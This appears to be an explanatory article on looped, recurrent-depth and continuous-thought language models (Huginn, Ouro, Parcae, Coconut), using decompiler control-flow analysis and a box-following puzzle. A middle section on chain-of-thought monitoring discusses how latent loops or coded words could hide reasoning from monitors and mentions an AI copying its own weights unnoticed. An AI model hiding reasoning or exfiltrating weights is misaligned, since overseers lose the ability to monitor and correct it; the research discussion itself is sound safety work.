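# Looped, recurrent-depth and continuous latent reasoning models as hidden control flow

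## What is control flow, and where are the loops in an ordinary transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It converts text into numbers, passes them through a fixed series of layers and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). To write longer text, it repeats this process for each token. Some variants can also repeat steps internally. Looped transformers and recurrent-depth models send the numbers through the same layers several times before producing a token. Continuous-thought models feed a vector of internal activations back in as the next input, in place of a token. All of these models can carry out many steps of a calculation without writing them out, which researchers call latent reasoning.

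An ordinary transformer suits two methods of finding out what a model is doing fairly well, because the order of steps inside the network never changes and its only loop runs through text. In circuit analysis, researchers search the network for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second program reads the text a model writes while working on a problem, called its chain of thought (CoT), and checks it for signs of trouble.

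### How a decompiler finds a loop

Control flow is the order in which a computation runs its steps, including which steps it skips or repeats and when it stops repeating them. Compiler engineers study it by dividing a program into basic blocks, stretches of instructions that always run from top to bottom with no jump in or out halfway. In the program's control-flow graph, each block is a node and each possible jump is an arrow. A branch is a block with more than one arrow leaving it. A back edge is an arrow that points to an earlier block, and it usually indicates a loop. *SoK* (Behner, Enders and Padilla, 2025), a review of how decompilers recover control flow, describes a graph without back edges as linear code with no loops.

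A small puzzle will serve as the example from here on. Eight numbered boxes each hold a slip of paper with the number of a box on it:

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Every number appears on exactly one slip, so the table is a permutation. The task is to start at box 1, follow the slips for *k* steps and report where you end up. For *k* = 5, the route is 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 3, so the answer is 3. Computer scientists call this pointer chasing. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), a paper on how many chain-of-thought tokens different tasks need, defines the general task as applying an unknown function *q* on *n* items some number of times, starting from 1. The obvious method is to look up *q*(1), then *q*(*q*(1)), and so on. With this method, no lookup can start until the previous one has finished, which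 makes the puzzle a good test of iteration.

As a program it takes a few lines:

```
x = 1
i = 0
while i < k:
    x = p[x]
    i = i + 1
return x
```

The graph has four blocks: the setup, the test `i < k`, the two lines of the body, and the return. The arrow from the body back to the test is the back edge. The loop's carried state is the two values kept from one pass to the next, `x` and `i`. The exit rule, which determines when a loop stops, is the test on `i`. The length of the program does not depend on *k*.

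Compiling this into machine code removes the word `while` and the variable names. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) also lists variable types, function boundaries and control structures among what is lost. Decompilers try to recover them. Traditional ones translate the machine code into an intermediate form, rebuild the control-flow graph, trace how values move through it, infer types, and then turn the graph back into loops and `if` statements.

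To recover a loop, the tool first finds its body. *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers* (2025) describes the well-behaved case, the natural loop, which has a back edge and a single block, called the head, where control enters. In *No More Gotos* (2015), Yakdan, Eschweiler and colleagues start from an initial set of loop blocks and keep adding successor blocks whose predecessors are all already in the loop, until the loop has at most one successor or no more blocks qualify. They then write the loop as an endless loop with a `break` at every exit and work out the exit rule from where the breaks are. In the pointer program, the endless loop would begin with "if `i` is not less than `k`, break". Because this conditional break is at the top, the loop becomes a `while` loop with the condition `i < k`, whereas a conditional break at the bottom would have made it a `do...while`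 loop.

The carried state shows up in the data flow. Many compilers and decompilers use an intermediate form in which each variable receives a value at only one place in the code. A variable that changes on every pass then needs an instruction at the head of the loop, called a phi, which selects either the value from before the loop or the value from the latest pass. For `x`, that means either 1 or the slip last read. Any value passed from one pass to the next must go through a phi, so an analyst can find the carried state by looking at the phis at the head of the loop.

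In practice, decompilers often fail at this in places. Yakdan and colleagues ran the leading commercial decompiler, Hex-Rays, on a sample of the Zeus malware and got 1,571 `goto` statements in 49,514 lines, or about one every 32 lines. Each marks a place where Hex-Rays found no loop or branch that fit the graph. But the analyst still has a graph to start from and can find its back edges.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a neural network's parameters to a program binary, its architecture to the processor, and its activations to the program's memory. Olah thinks the central task is to split the activations into parts that can be understood separately, much as a reverse engineer has to split raw memory into variables. His table of parallels leaves out control flow, which hardly matters for an ordinary transformer.

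### One forward pass

If the table of boxes and the question go into a transformer as text, software splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. We write *h*(*i*, 0) for the vector at position *i* before the first layer, and *h*(*i*, ℓ) for the vector at that position after layer ℓ. A model with *L* layers computes *h*(*i*, 1), then *h*(*i*, 2), and so on up to *h*(*i*, *L*).

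Each layer has two parts, and each part adds its result to the vector that is already there:

- *u*(*i*) = *h*(*i*, ℓ−1) + attention over *h*(1, ℓ−1), …, *h*(*i*, ℓ−1)
- *h*(*i*, ℓ) = *u*(*i*) + feed-forward(*u*(*i*))

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so a result from layer 3 can stay there until layer 20 uses it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In its course on the structure of transformers, the Bau Lab credits the idea to a post by Anthropic.

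Attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at position *i* with the keys at position *i* and all earlier positions, turns the matches into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. After layer *L*, the model completes the forward pass by converting the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

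The keys and values at earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so software keeps them in memory in a KV cache. For each new token, the model then only has to run its layers at the new position, where attention uses the cached keys and values from all earlier positions.

The control-flow graph of a transformer's forward pass is *L* blocks in a row, with no back edge and no exit rule. The source code usually contains a `for` loop over the layers, but the count is constant and every layer has its own weights, so a programmer could write the loop out as a straight sequence without changing the computation. Every token goes through all *L* layers, whether it is easy or hard.

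The input does affect where the data goes. The attention weights depend on the content of the text, so a position that holds the number 4 can draw on the entry for box 4, much as `p[x]` reads from a memory address the program has just computed. Some models also have gates that create real branches. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router picks a few of the many feed-forward blocks to run for each token. All the connections still point forward, so a path through the network can vary in width and route but cannot loop.

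In the simplest scheme for following the slips in one pass, each layer does one lookup. The last position starts with box 1, one layer fetches 4, the next fetches 7, and after five layers its vector holds 3. A model that worked this way would fail once *k* exceeded the number of layers.

A better scheme is to build tables that cover more steps at a time. An early layer can copy the whole table to the last position, since it is only eight small numbers. The next layer combines the table with itself to get a table of double steps (box 1 leads to 7, box 7 leads to 8). The layer after that combines the double steps in the same way to get a table of fourfold steps, in which box 1 leads to 8. One more single step leads from 8 to 3. For *k* = 5 this saves little or nothing, but for *k* = 1,000 it replaces a thousand lookups with about ten rounds of doubling. With this permutation, even the doubling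 is unnecessary for *k* = 1,000, because the permutation returns to its start every eight steps and 1,000 is a multiple of eight.

Some researchers make the test harder by changing the permutation at every step, which removes that last trick. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies such a task and cites an earlier proof that a transformer can solve a more general version with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. When the table is long, the doubling also depends on the transformer's ability to work on many positions at once. Older-style recurrent layers lack this ability because they go through the input one item at a time. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that, on a closely related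 task, a stack of these layers needs either at least *k* layers or a width that grows at least in proportion to *N*/*k*⁶, where *N* is the length of the input.

None of this removes the limit on what a single pass can compute. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) presents evidence that questions with *k* linked steps need more layers as *k* rises. The paper's general argument, which uses permutations of five items, relies on an unproven conjecture about complexity classes. Proving a comparable bound for the exact task in the paper's experiments appears to be an open problem.

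### The loop that runs through text

A transformer gets past the ceiling by writing out intermediate results. Generating text is a true loop, in which the model runs a forward pass, software picks a token from the resulting probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If asked to show its work on the puzzle, a model can write "4", and the next pass has that 4 among its inputs. One lookup gives 7, the next pass gives 2, and so on, so no single pass has to do more than one step.

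| | Program | One forward pass | Written chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| What repeats | the lookup | nothing | the whole forward pass |
| Carried state | `x` and `i` | none | the text so far |
| Exit rule | `i` reaches `k` | none | an end marker or a length limit |
| Steps it can follow | any number | what fits in *L* layers | what fits in the length limit |

The entry "the text so far" leaves out the KV cache, which also lasts from one pass to the next and holds far more than the words, because the cache carries information only upward through the layers. Layer 10 at a new position can use what layer 9 and the layers below it produced at earlier positions, but never what layer 30 produced there. Each step along a path through the cache uses at least one layer, so a path that doesn't pass through the text is at most *L* layers long, however many positions it crosses.

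*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a waste, because the lower layers cannot use the high-level results the model has already computed for earlier text. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes the one route from the top layer back to the bottom. The final vector at position *i* gives a set of probabilities, the probabilities give a token, and the token becomes the layer-0 vector at position *i*+1. This route is very narrow, since a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up more than 65,000.

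A transformer can't send an intermediate result from a late layer back to an earlier one without writing it out as a token, and this causes identifiable errors. The same paper cites a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions with two linked steps, such as "who is the mother of the singer of this song?". Sometimes a model worked out the first answer (the singer) so late in the stack that too few layers remained for the second. When the experimenters inserted that late vector at an earlier layer, they corrected up to 66% of the failures.

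*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) gives a partial answer to how much writing a task needs, for a network with just one layer. If the layer has *H* attention heads, vectors of length *d* and numbers of *p* bits, repeated lookups over *n* items take a number of chain-of-thought steps at least proportional to the square root of *n*/(*Hdp*). In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, each hold half of the puzzle, with her slips pointing into his boxes and his slips pointing into hers. If the layer could solve the puzzle in *R* written steps, Alice and Bob could imitate it by exchanging 2*RH*(*d*+1)*p* bits, and earlier work in communication theory had established the minimum number of bits they need. The bound is too weak to matter for eight boxes, since *Hdp* in any real layer is vastly larger than eight, and it does not cover networks with many layers. It does show that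 the need for intermediate steps depends partly on how much information can move at once, as well as on depth.

### The argument that long reasoning must appear in writing

The safety case for reading a model's chain of thought depends on this wiring. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Their argument is roughly that the most severe harms an AI system could cause, such as copying its own weights out of a company's servers unnoticed, probably take planning, and planning takes working memory to store and retrieve intermediate results. In a transformer, any long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the chain of thought at some point, so for hard enough tasks the text must serve as that memory. Because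 models learn from human writing, people can by default read what they put there.

The premise about wiring holds for the standard design, although some schemes that let layers share cached keys and values break it. It also implies that a model cannot get the extra depth by writing filler, because a word that would be the same whatever the intermediate result was carries no information about that result back to the lower layers.

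Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the premise about readability is an observation about current models. Nothing in the architecture would stop a model from writing "banana" for box 4 and "teapot" for box 7. They say one thing that could make the text less legible is heavier reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers however it reaches them. They also point out that the argument shows only that some of the reasoning will be in the text. The part a monitor most needs might be in the activations, while the text looks harmless.

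How much this matters depends on how much a model can do in one pass. For the eight boxes and *k* = 5, a model of ordinary depth may not need to write anything. If it writes out the steps anyway, it does so from habit, and Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the necessity of doing so. A monitor can use the habit, but training could remove it, and a clean transcript on an easy task is weak evidence that nothing bad happened. Some dangerous actions may not take much reasoning. As models learn to do more complex reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write out their steps. Korbak and colleagues therefore include tests of how well models reason within a single forward pass among the evaluations they want researchers to develop.

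Tomek Korbak stated the conditions more plainly in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025). The claim holds for tasks that a model cannot complete without a chain of thought, and for transformers "as opposed to some other architectures". Korbak also thinks that critics overstate how often the written reasoning misleads, because they tend to test models on problems easy enough to solve without it. On such problems, the text can fail to reflect how the model reached its answer. He pointed to work from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Google DeepMind suggesting that the text becomes more faithful as tasks get harder. That seems a fair reply for today's transformers, but it depends on their having no route from later layers back to earlier ones except through the text they write.

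### Two places to add a hidden loop

A designer can add that route in two places. One is across depth, inside a single forward pass. A back edge, missing from the ordinary transformer's straight row of layers, sends the output of a block of layers back to the block's input at the same position before any token comes out. The carried state is the vector at each position, and the exit rule can be a fixed count, a learned gate or a test of whether the vector has stopped changing. In the puzzle, a block that has learned to do one lookup could run five times and go from 1 to 3 without writing any intermediate steps.

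The other place for a loop is across token positions, where late-layer results at one position go straight to the early layers at the next, either alongside the token or instead of it. In the Feedback Transformer, which Fan and colleagues built in 2020, even the lowest layer at a new position can use the highest-level results from earlier ones. The model loses much of the transformer's ability to process a whole text in parallel, because each position has to wait for the one before. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) passes the output of each sublayer to the same depth and below at the next position. It also adds the final vector from the previous position to the next token's input, on the grounds that this vector preserves more information about the alternatives than the single token selected. A model of this kind can produce ordinary sentences while also passing vectors between positions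 that can carry much more information than the tokens.

Korbak and colleagues name latent reasoning models among the developments that could end the advantage they describe. How much a reader can still learn about the computation depends on where the loop runs. If it runs across token positions, each step takes up a position, so someone with access to the full sequence can at least count the steps. But a model that loops across depth can do one lookup or fifty before producing a single token, and a reader can't tell from the text how many it did.

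## How do looped and recurrent-depth transformers work?

A looped transformer has its back edge across depth, and one formula covers every design in this section:

*h*(*t*+1) = *F*(*h*(*t*), *x*)

Here *x* is the input text in vector form, *h*(*t*) is the carried state, meaning the vectors at all positions after *t* passes, and *F* is the shared block, which has the same weights on every pass. After the last pass, the model turns *h*(*T*) into a prediction, where *T* is the loop count.

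If training has produced a block that does one lookup per pass, the model can solve the eight-box example with *k* = 5 in five passes. The answer is read from the vector at the last position of the prompt. On the first pass, attention picks up the instruction to start at box 1, finds the entry for that box, and adds the number on its slip, 4, to this vector. The second pass uses the same weights, but the vector now contains a 4, so the query matches the entry for box 4 and attention fetches 7. The next three passes fetch 2, 8 and 3, and the output layer turns the last of these into the token "3".

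This block doesn't count its passes. If the software always ran eight, the block would continue from 3 to 6, 5 and 1, and the model would answer 1. Either the loop count has to match *k*, or the vector has to hold the number of steps remaining as well as the current box, just as the program carried `i` alongside `x`. A trained block doesn't have to work this way. It could build tables of double steps instead.

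### The Universal Transformer

Looping is nearly as old as the transformer. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) replaced the stack of different layers with a single layer applied repeatedly. They wanted to combine the transformer's ability to process all positions at once with recurrent networks' tendency to learn repeated procedures. Ordinary transformers of the time often failed at tasks as simple as copying a string longer than any in their training data.

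One pass of their model has two steps:

- *A* = norm(*h*(*t*) + *P*(*t*) + attention(*h*(*t*) + *P*(*t*)))
- *h*(*t*+1) = norm(*A* + transition(*A*))

"Norm" rescales each vector to a standard size, and "transition" is a small network that works on each position separately. *P*(*t*) is a fixed pattern of numbers that encodes the position and the pass number, so this block does receive a count of passes. Dehghani and colleagues also built a version that stops separately at each position, and a later section covers its exit rule.

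The bAbI benchmark has 20 question-answering tasks about short stories. An ordinary transformer trained on all 20 tasks together, using the larger of two training sets, got 22.1% of answers wrong and failed 12 tasks. A Universal Transformer trained the same way got 0.47% wrong and failed none. The ordinary transformer overfitted at every size tested, so the difference is better evidence about how well each network learns from little data than about what each could represent.

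Over the next few years, researchers used shared layers mainly to shrink models. ALBERT, a 2019 language model cited in *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026), reused weights across its layers to save parameters. The deep equilibrium model, from the same year, also builds on shared layers, but it skips the repeated passes and solves directly for the state that another pass would leave unchanged.

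### Huginn: prelude, core and coda

The first looped language model with billions of parameters came from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They named it Huginn, after one of Odin's ravens. It has 3.5 billion parameters, and they trained it on about 800 billion tokens. It is a recurrent-depth model, meaning that only a middle block repeats and the user can change the number of repeats when running it:

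- *e* = prelude(*x*)
- *s*(0) = random numbers
- *s*(*i*) = core(*e*, *s*(*i*−1)), for *i* from 1 to *r*
- prediction = coda(*s*(*r*))

The prelude has two layers, the core has four and the coda has two. Geiping and colleagues chose this split because earlier studies of ordinary models found that the first and last layers differ noticeably from the rest, while the middle ones are largely interchangeable. The prelude turns tokens into a form the core can work on, and the coda turns the core's output into a prediction.

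Each pass of the core begins with an adapter, a learned matrix that maps the concatenated prelude output *e* and current state *s* to one vector of the usual length. Adding the two vectors worked equally well in small models, but the learned matrix worked best at full size.

The state starts as random noise because Geiping and colleagues wanted the loop to settle into the same state from any starting point, a property called path independence. For the same reason, they did not give the core the pass number. When they tried including it, the resulting models could not run for more passes than they had in training.

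During training, the loop count *r* also varies at random. It averages about 32, but most draws are lower and a few are far higher. The training code samples τ from a normal distribution with mean log(32) − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2, then samples *r* − 1 from a Poisson distribution with mean e^τ. The coda therefore has to produce a good prediction whether the loop has run 10 times or 50.

Training with long loops normally takes a lot of memory, because backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust the weights, goes backwards through the computation and needs the intermediate vectors from every step. Geiping and colleagues go back through only the last eight passes, so backpropagating through a longer loop takes no more memory than through one of eight passes. The prelude still learns at every training step, because *e* enters each of those eight passes directly. But the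 core gets no direct signal about how its earlier passes affected the result, which may limit how well it can learn procedures whose opening steps matter.

### Why the input has to come back on every pass

Geiping and colleagues explain the re-injection of *e* by comparing it to gradient descent, a method that finds the lowest point of a function by taking repeated small steps downhill. Suppose the data is the number 3, the function is the squared distance from 3, and each step covers half the remaining distance. Starting from 0, the steps lead to 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on. Starting from 100, they also end up within a tenth of 3 after ten steps. Every step uses the target, so a rule that received the 3 only at the beginning could not move towards it from an arbitrary point.

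The example also shows a tension between stability and memory. A path-independent loop settles in the same state from any start, so its final state retains no information about where it started. If the question entered only through the starting state, the loop would settle on the same answer to every question. A path-independent loop therefore needs the input on every pass.

A model that runs only a few passes can work without being given the input again on each pass, because its state doesn't have to settle before it stops. The Universal Transformer's encoder, which reads the input, receives the words only once, as the initial state *h*(0). Its decoder, which writes the output, attends to the finished encoding on every pass.

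### Keeping the state under control

Repeating a block magnifies its small faults. If each pass makes the vectors at different positions slightly more alike, 32 passes can make them identical. Geiping and colleagues report that this happened in Huginn's first full-scale training run. The correlation between the vectors at different positions went to 1.0, so every token in the text had the same vector, and learning stalled.

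For the second run, they added the learned adapter, rescaled the token vectors and placed the normalisation steps more conventionally. The model recovered from an early collapse and began to learn. But it predicted equally well with one pass or 32, because it had learned to ignore the incoming state, so the loop in the code contributed nothing useful. The third run succeeded after they put normalisation steps both before and after each part of every layer and cut the learning rate to a tenth of the first run's. All of these choices had made little difference in small models.

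Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, give a more general account of why looped models become unstable. They rewrite one pass as

*h*(*t*+1) = *A* *h*(*t*) + *B* *e* + *R*(*h*(*t*), *e*)

where the matrix *A* sets how much of the old state survives, *B* sets how much of the input comes in, and *R* stands for everything nonlinear that the transformer layers add. Then they drop *R* and study what is left. If *h* were a single number, the behaviour would depend on *A* alone. At *A* = 0.5 the old state fades and *h* settles. At *A* = 1 it grows by the same amount on each pass, and at *A* = 1.1 the starting value is 21 times larger after 32 passes. For a matrix, the corresponding quantity is the spectral radius, which determines whether repeated multiplication shrinks or stretches a vector in the long run.

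Models that add the input to the state have a spectral radius of exactly 1, which is the border of instability. Huginn's learned adapter allows any value. When Prairie and colleagues trained models of Huginn's type without the extra normalisation, the runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while the runs that converged had stayed below 1.

Their own model, Parcae, prevents such growth in the linear part by making *A* a diagonal matrix and computing its diagonal entries with a formula that only gives values between 0 and 1. It also normalises *e* before the loop, which stopped sudden jumps in the loss late in training. Of the five learning rates tested, the unprotected looped model converged at one, the model with extra normalisation at two, and Parcae at all five. Because the analysis drops *R*, it cannot guarantee that the full network is stable, so these training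 runs are the stronger evidence.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a different safeguard, a gate that starts with a bias towards copying the old state unchanged and opens only through training. This initial bias helps the training signal travel back through many passes.

### Looping the whole stack

Ouro, a model from ByteDance and several universities, has no prelude or coda. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it runs the full stack of an ordinary transformer four times in a row, with the top layer's output going straight back into the bottom layer. Only the steps that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions are outside the loop. The paper's equation for the loop doesn't add the input back in on each pass, so the state has to carry whatever later passes need from the question.

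Ouro was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. Zhu and colleagues started with eight passes but cut this to four after the loss spiked. They suspect that errors in the training signal compound as it goes back through many passes. At the same point, they made the larger of their two models by duplicating the 24 layers to get 48. During training, the model makes a prediction after every pass, and a learned exit gate weights each prediction.

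*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) describes an even shorter loop. The model, from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, has 3 billion parameters, not counting the token vectors, and runs its whole stack twice. In the lab's tests, more passes improved results only marginally and made training much slower and less stable.

A looped model's effective depth is the number of layers a token passes through, counting each repeat. In a model with a prelude, a core and a coda, this is the number of core layers times the loop count, plus the number of layers in the prelude and coda. In a model that loops its whole stack, it is the total number of layers times the loop count. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its whole stack twice, so its effective depth is twice its number of stored layers.

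| Model | Stored layers | Layers that repeat | Loop count | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8 | 4 | 32 | 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 48 | 4 | 192 |

Ouro-2.6B is deeper than Huginn even though it makes far fewer passes, because each of its passes runs 48 layers and each of Huginn's runs only four. Two models with the same effective depth can also differ greatly in how much of that depth comes from repeating layers. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) analyses Huginn by unrolling it, treating each pass as a separate copy of the core, which gives a sequence of 132 layers with only eight distinct sets of weights.

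### Adjustable depth, and loops added afterwards

A model trained with one loop count often works badly with another. Ciccone and colleagues designed LoopFormer to work at any count up to a maximum. They treat the loop as running from time 0 to time 1, and on every pass they give the block the current time and the size of the next step. Each step is 1/8 with eight passes and 1/4 with four, so the block can make larger changes when there are fewer passes.

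Each LoopFormer training step runs the full loop and a shorter one of random length. The training loss is the sum of the full loop's prediction error, a tenth of the shorter loop's error, and a tenth of a penalty for any difference between their results. Geiping and colleagues found that feeding in the pass number hurt performance, but they wanted a model that could run past its usual loop count, while LoopFormer only has to work at or below its maximum.

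Other teams add loops to models that have already been trained. The first layer of the new loop was trained on the output of the layer below it, but now it must also take the output of the loop's last layer as input. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) treats this mismatch and the preservation of the original model's abilities as central problems. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, gradually increase the number of loops during further training. For a given amount of computation, their converted models did better on mathematics than the original models did after ordinary further training. *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) applies much the same prelude, core and coda structure to models that take images as well as text.

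The Nanbeige lab found that training a looped model from the start worked significantly better than converting an existing model. The two results are compatible, because conversion may well be the best use of an existing model even if new models should be looped from the start.

Some much smaller looped networks solve puzzles instead of writing text. The best known are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025. Huginn repeats a single block, but HRM and TRM have a loop inside a loop, a design that Prairie and colleagues class as hierarchical. The inner loop updates a working state several times, then the outer loop updates a second state, and the inner loop starts again from there.

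### What the benchmark results compare

Looped models often match ordinary ones with two or three times as many parameters. What that means depends on what the experimenters kept equal.

| Looped model | Baseline | Test | Looped | Baseline | Kept equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5B parameters, 32 loops, 180B tokens | Same size without looping, 180B tokens | GSM8K | 10.2 | 2.2 | Parameters, data |
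| Parcae, 1.3B, 8 loops, 100B tokens | Transformer, 1.3B, 100B tokens | Core | 28.4 | 25.5 | Parameters, data |
| LoopFormer, 3 layers, 8 loops, 25B tokens | Transformer, 24 layers, about 1B, 25B tokens | Average of ten language tasks | 44.8 | 45.3 | Compute per token, data |
| Ouro-1.4B, 4 loops, 7.7T tokens | Qwen3-4B, 36T tokens | MMLU-Pro | 48.6 | 51.4 | Neither |
| Ouro-2.6B, 4 loops, 7.7T tokens | Qwen3-8B, 36T tokens | MMLU-Pro | 55.7 | 53.7 | Neither |
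| Nanbeige4.2-3B, 2 loops, 28T tokens | Qwen3.5-4B | MMLU-Pro | 63.8 | 51.8 | Neither |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro contains exam questions from many subjects, and Core combines several standard tests. The Huginn row shows an early checkpoint because Geiping and colleagues trained the baseline only that far. At the end of its training, Huginn scored about 42% on GSM8K with 32 passes and zero with one, so its ability to solve these problems depends on the loop.

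With equal parameters and data, looping clearly helps, but the looped model also does far more arithmetic for each token. Parcae runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so it performs about 3.3 times as many layer applications as its baseline. The comparison shows that a developer with a fixed number of parameters can improve quality by using more compute.

LoopFormer instead compares models at about equal compute. Its three layers, run eight times, use about as much compute per token as 24 separate layers run once. The 24-layer model does slightly better on the ten tasks and has a larger lead at predicting text, with a perplexity of 9.49 against 10.28 (lower is better), but LoopFormer gets that close with an eighth of the layers. A looped model without LoopFormer's timing signals did worse, scoring 42.9 on the ten tasks.

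Developers can also spend extra compute on more training text instead of more loops. Prairie and colleagues compared the two options for models of fixed size. At the smallest budgets, a model with 140 million parameters did better on Core without looping. At the largest budget for that size, the model scored 16.2 with ten loops and less text, and 15.0 with a single pass and more text. The best loop count rose roughly as the 0.4 power of the compute budget, and the best amount of text as the 0.78 power. The experiments used models of at most 370 million parameters and did not test spending the extra compute on a larger unlooped model, which a developer with plenty of memory would probably do.

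Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer would. They roughly compare it with a model of that size, OLMo-2-32B, after the same 800 billion tokens. Huginn scored higher on GSM8K, a mathematics test (about 43% against 32%), and led by about five points on each of two coding tests. It scored far lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (31% against 59%). These results may mean that Huginn reasons well but stores few facts, but they may also reflect its training data, which leaned heavily towards mathematics and code.

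The Ouro comparisons are the most impressive and the hardest to interpret. Ouro-1.4B scored 82.4 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, against 59.6 for Qwen3-4B, a conventional model from Alibaba, but trailed it on MMLU by 67.4 to 73.2. Looping may account for only part of Ouro's lead on MATH500, because the two models' training data differed throughout and Ouro's later training stages included many worked questions and answers. Zhu and colleagues write that the version of Ouro-2.6B trained for long reasoning matches or exceeds 8-billion-parameter models on several mathematics and science tests. But on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it solved 50.3% of problems at the first attempt, against 66.7% for Qwen3-8B.

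Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 16 points higher on MMLU-Pro than the lab's previous model, but it is again unclear how much of the gain came from looping, because the lab had also enlarged and refined the training data.

In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and unlooped models both store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, but the looped models were much better at tasks that required combining facts. This is roughly what one would expect, since repeating a layer adds computation steps but no parameters in which to store more facts.

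### What looping saves and what it costs

The clearest saving is in parameters. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes a model that runs two layers, then ten layers twice, then two more. Its effective depth is 24 layers, but it stores only 14. Those layers have 180 million parameters, compared with 308 million in the layers of a standard model of the same depth and width. Having fewer parameters reduces memory use, the storage space needed on a phone or laptop, and traffic between processors during training.

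Looping doesn't reduce the arithmetic for each token. Huginn's core has 1.5 billion parameters, and running it 32 times takes about as much compute as using 48 billion parameters once. Ouro-2.6B makes four passes through nearly all its weights, so each token takes more compute than in an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) describes this as a trade of compute for accuracy. In that paper, Ouro-2.6B solved 26.7% of the 2026 AIME problems after further training. A conventional 4-billion-parameter model with its own further training solved 3.3%, but used much less compute per token.

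The passes also have to run one after another, so each adds to the delay before a token appears. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that looping also takes more memory, because standard software keeps separate keys and values for each pass and the KV cache therefore grows in proportion to the loop count. For long texts, this can cancel much of the memory saved by having fewer weights. The Nanbeige lab tried making both passes share one cache. This halved the cache's size but gave consistently smaller performance gains, so the lab kept the separate caches.

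Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second pass effectively doubled attention's peak memory use on a computer with 32 GiB of memory. Fixing the software's other bugs did not make the model usable for long tasks, so Halloran processed the prompt in smaller chunks, which let the model handle texts 2.7 times as long.

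## How do models reason in continuous thoughts instead of words?

Continuous-thought models loop across positions instead of depth, passing the final vector from one position to the next several times before producing any text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought".

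### How Coconut works

Coconut switches between a language mode and a latent mode. They differ only in what the model receives as its next input:

- language mode: *h*(*i*+1, 0) = the vector for the token picked from *h*(*i*, *L*)
- latent mode: *h*(*i*+1, 0) = *h*(*i*, *L*)

Special markers in the sequence start and end the latent mode. Each vector the model passes along between them is a continuous thought. The KV cache works as usual, so later positions can still attend to the question and to earlier thoughts.

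On the eight-box puzzle with *k* = 5, a Coconut model's last vector after reading the question could contain the 4. This vector becomes the next input, and the next pass looks up box 4 and produces a vector containing 7. Two more passes produce 2 and 8. The model then leaves latent mode and writes "3", so the text contains only the question and the answer.

The exit rule can be a small classifier that learns when to stop, or a fixed number of thoughts. Hao and colleagues found that the two worked about equally well and mostly used the fixed number.

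An ordinary language model has never received its own output vectors as inputs, so it needs training to use them. Hao and colleagues start with written solutions and replace the steps from the front, a few at a time. With one thought per step, the stages for the puzzle would look like this:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 7, 2, 8, answer 3 |
| 1 | thought, 7, 2, 8, answer 3 |
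| 2 | thought, thought, 2, 8, answer 3 |
| 4 | thought, thought, thought, thought, answer 3 |

The training loss covers only the text that remains. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the loss at stage *k* as

−log *p*(steps *k*+1 to *M* | *h*ₖ, *x*)

where *x* is the question, *M* is the number of steps in the full solution and *h*ₖ is the latest thought. Nothing in this formula compares the first thought with the "4" it replaced. The thought only has to help the model write what comes next.

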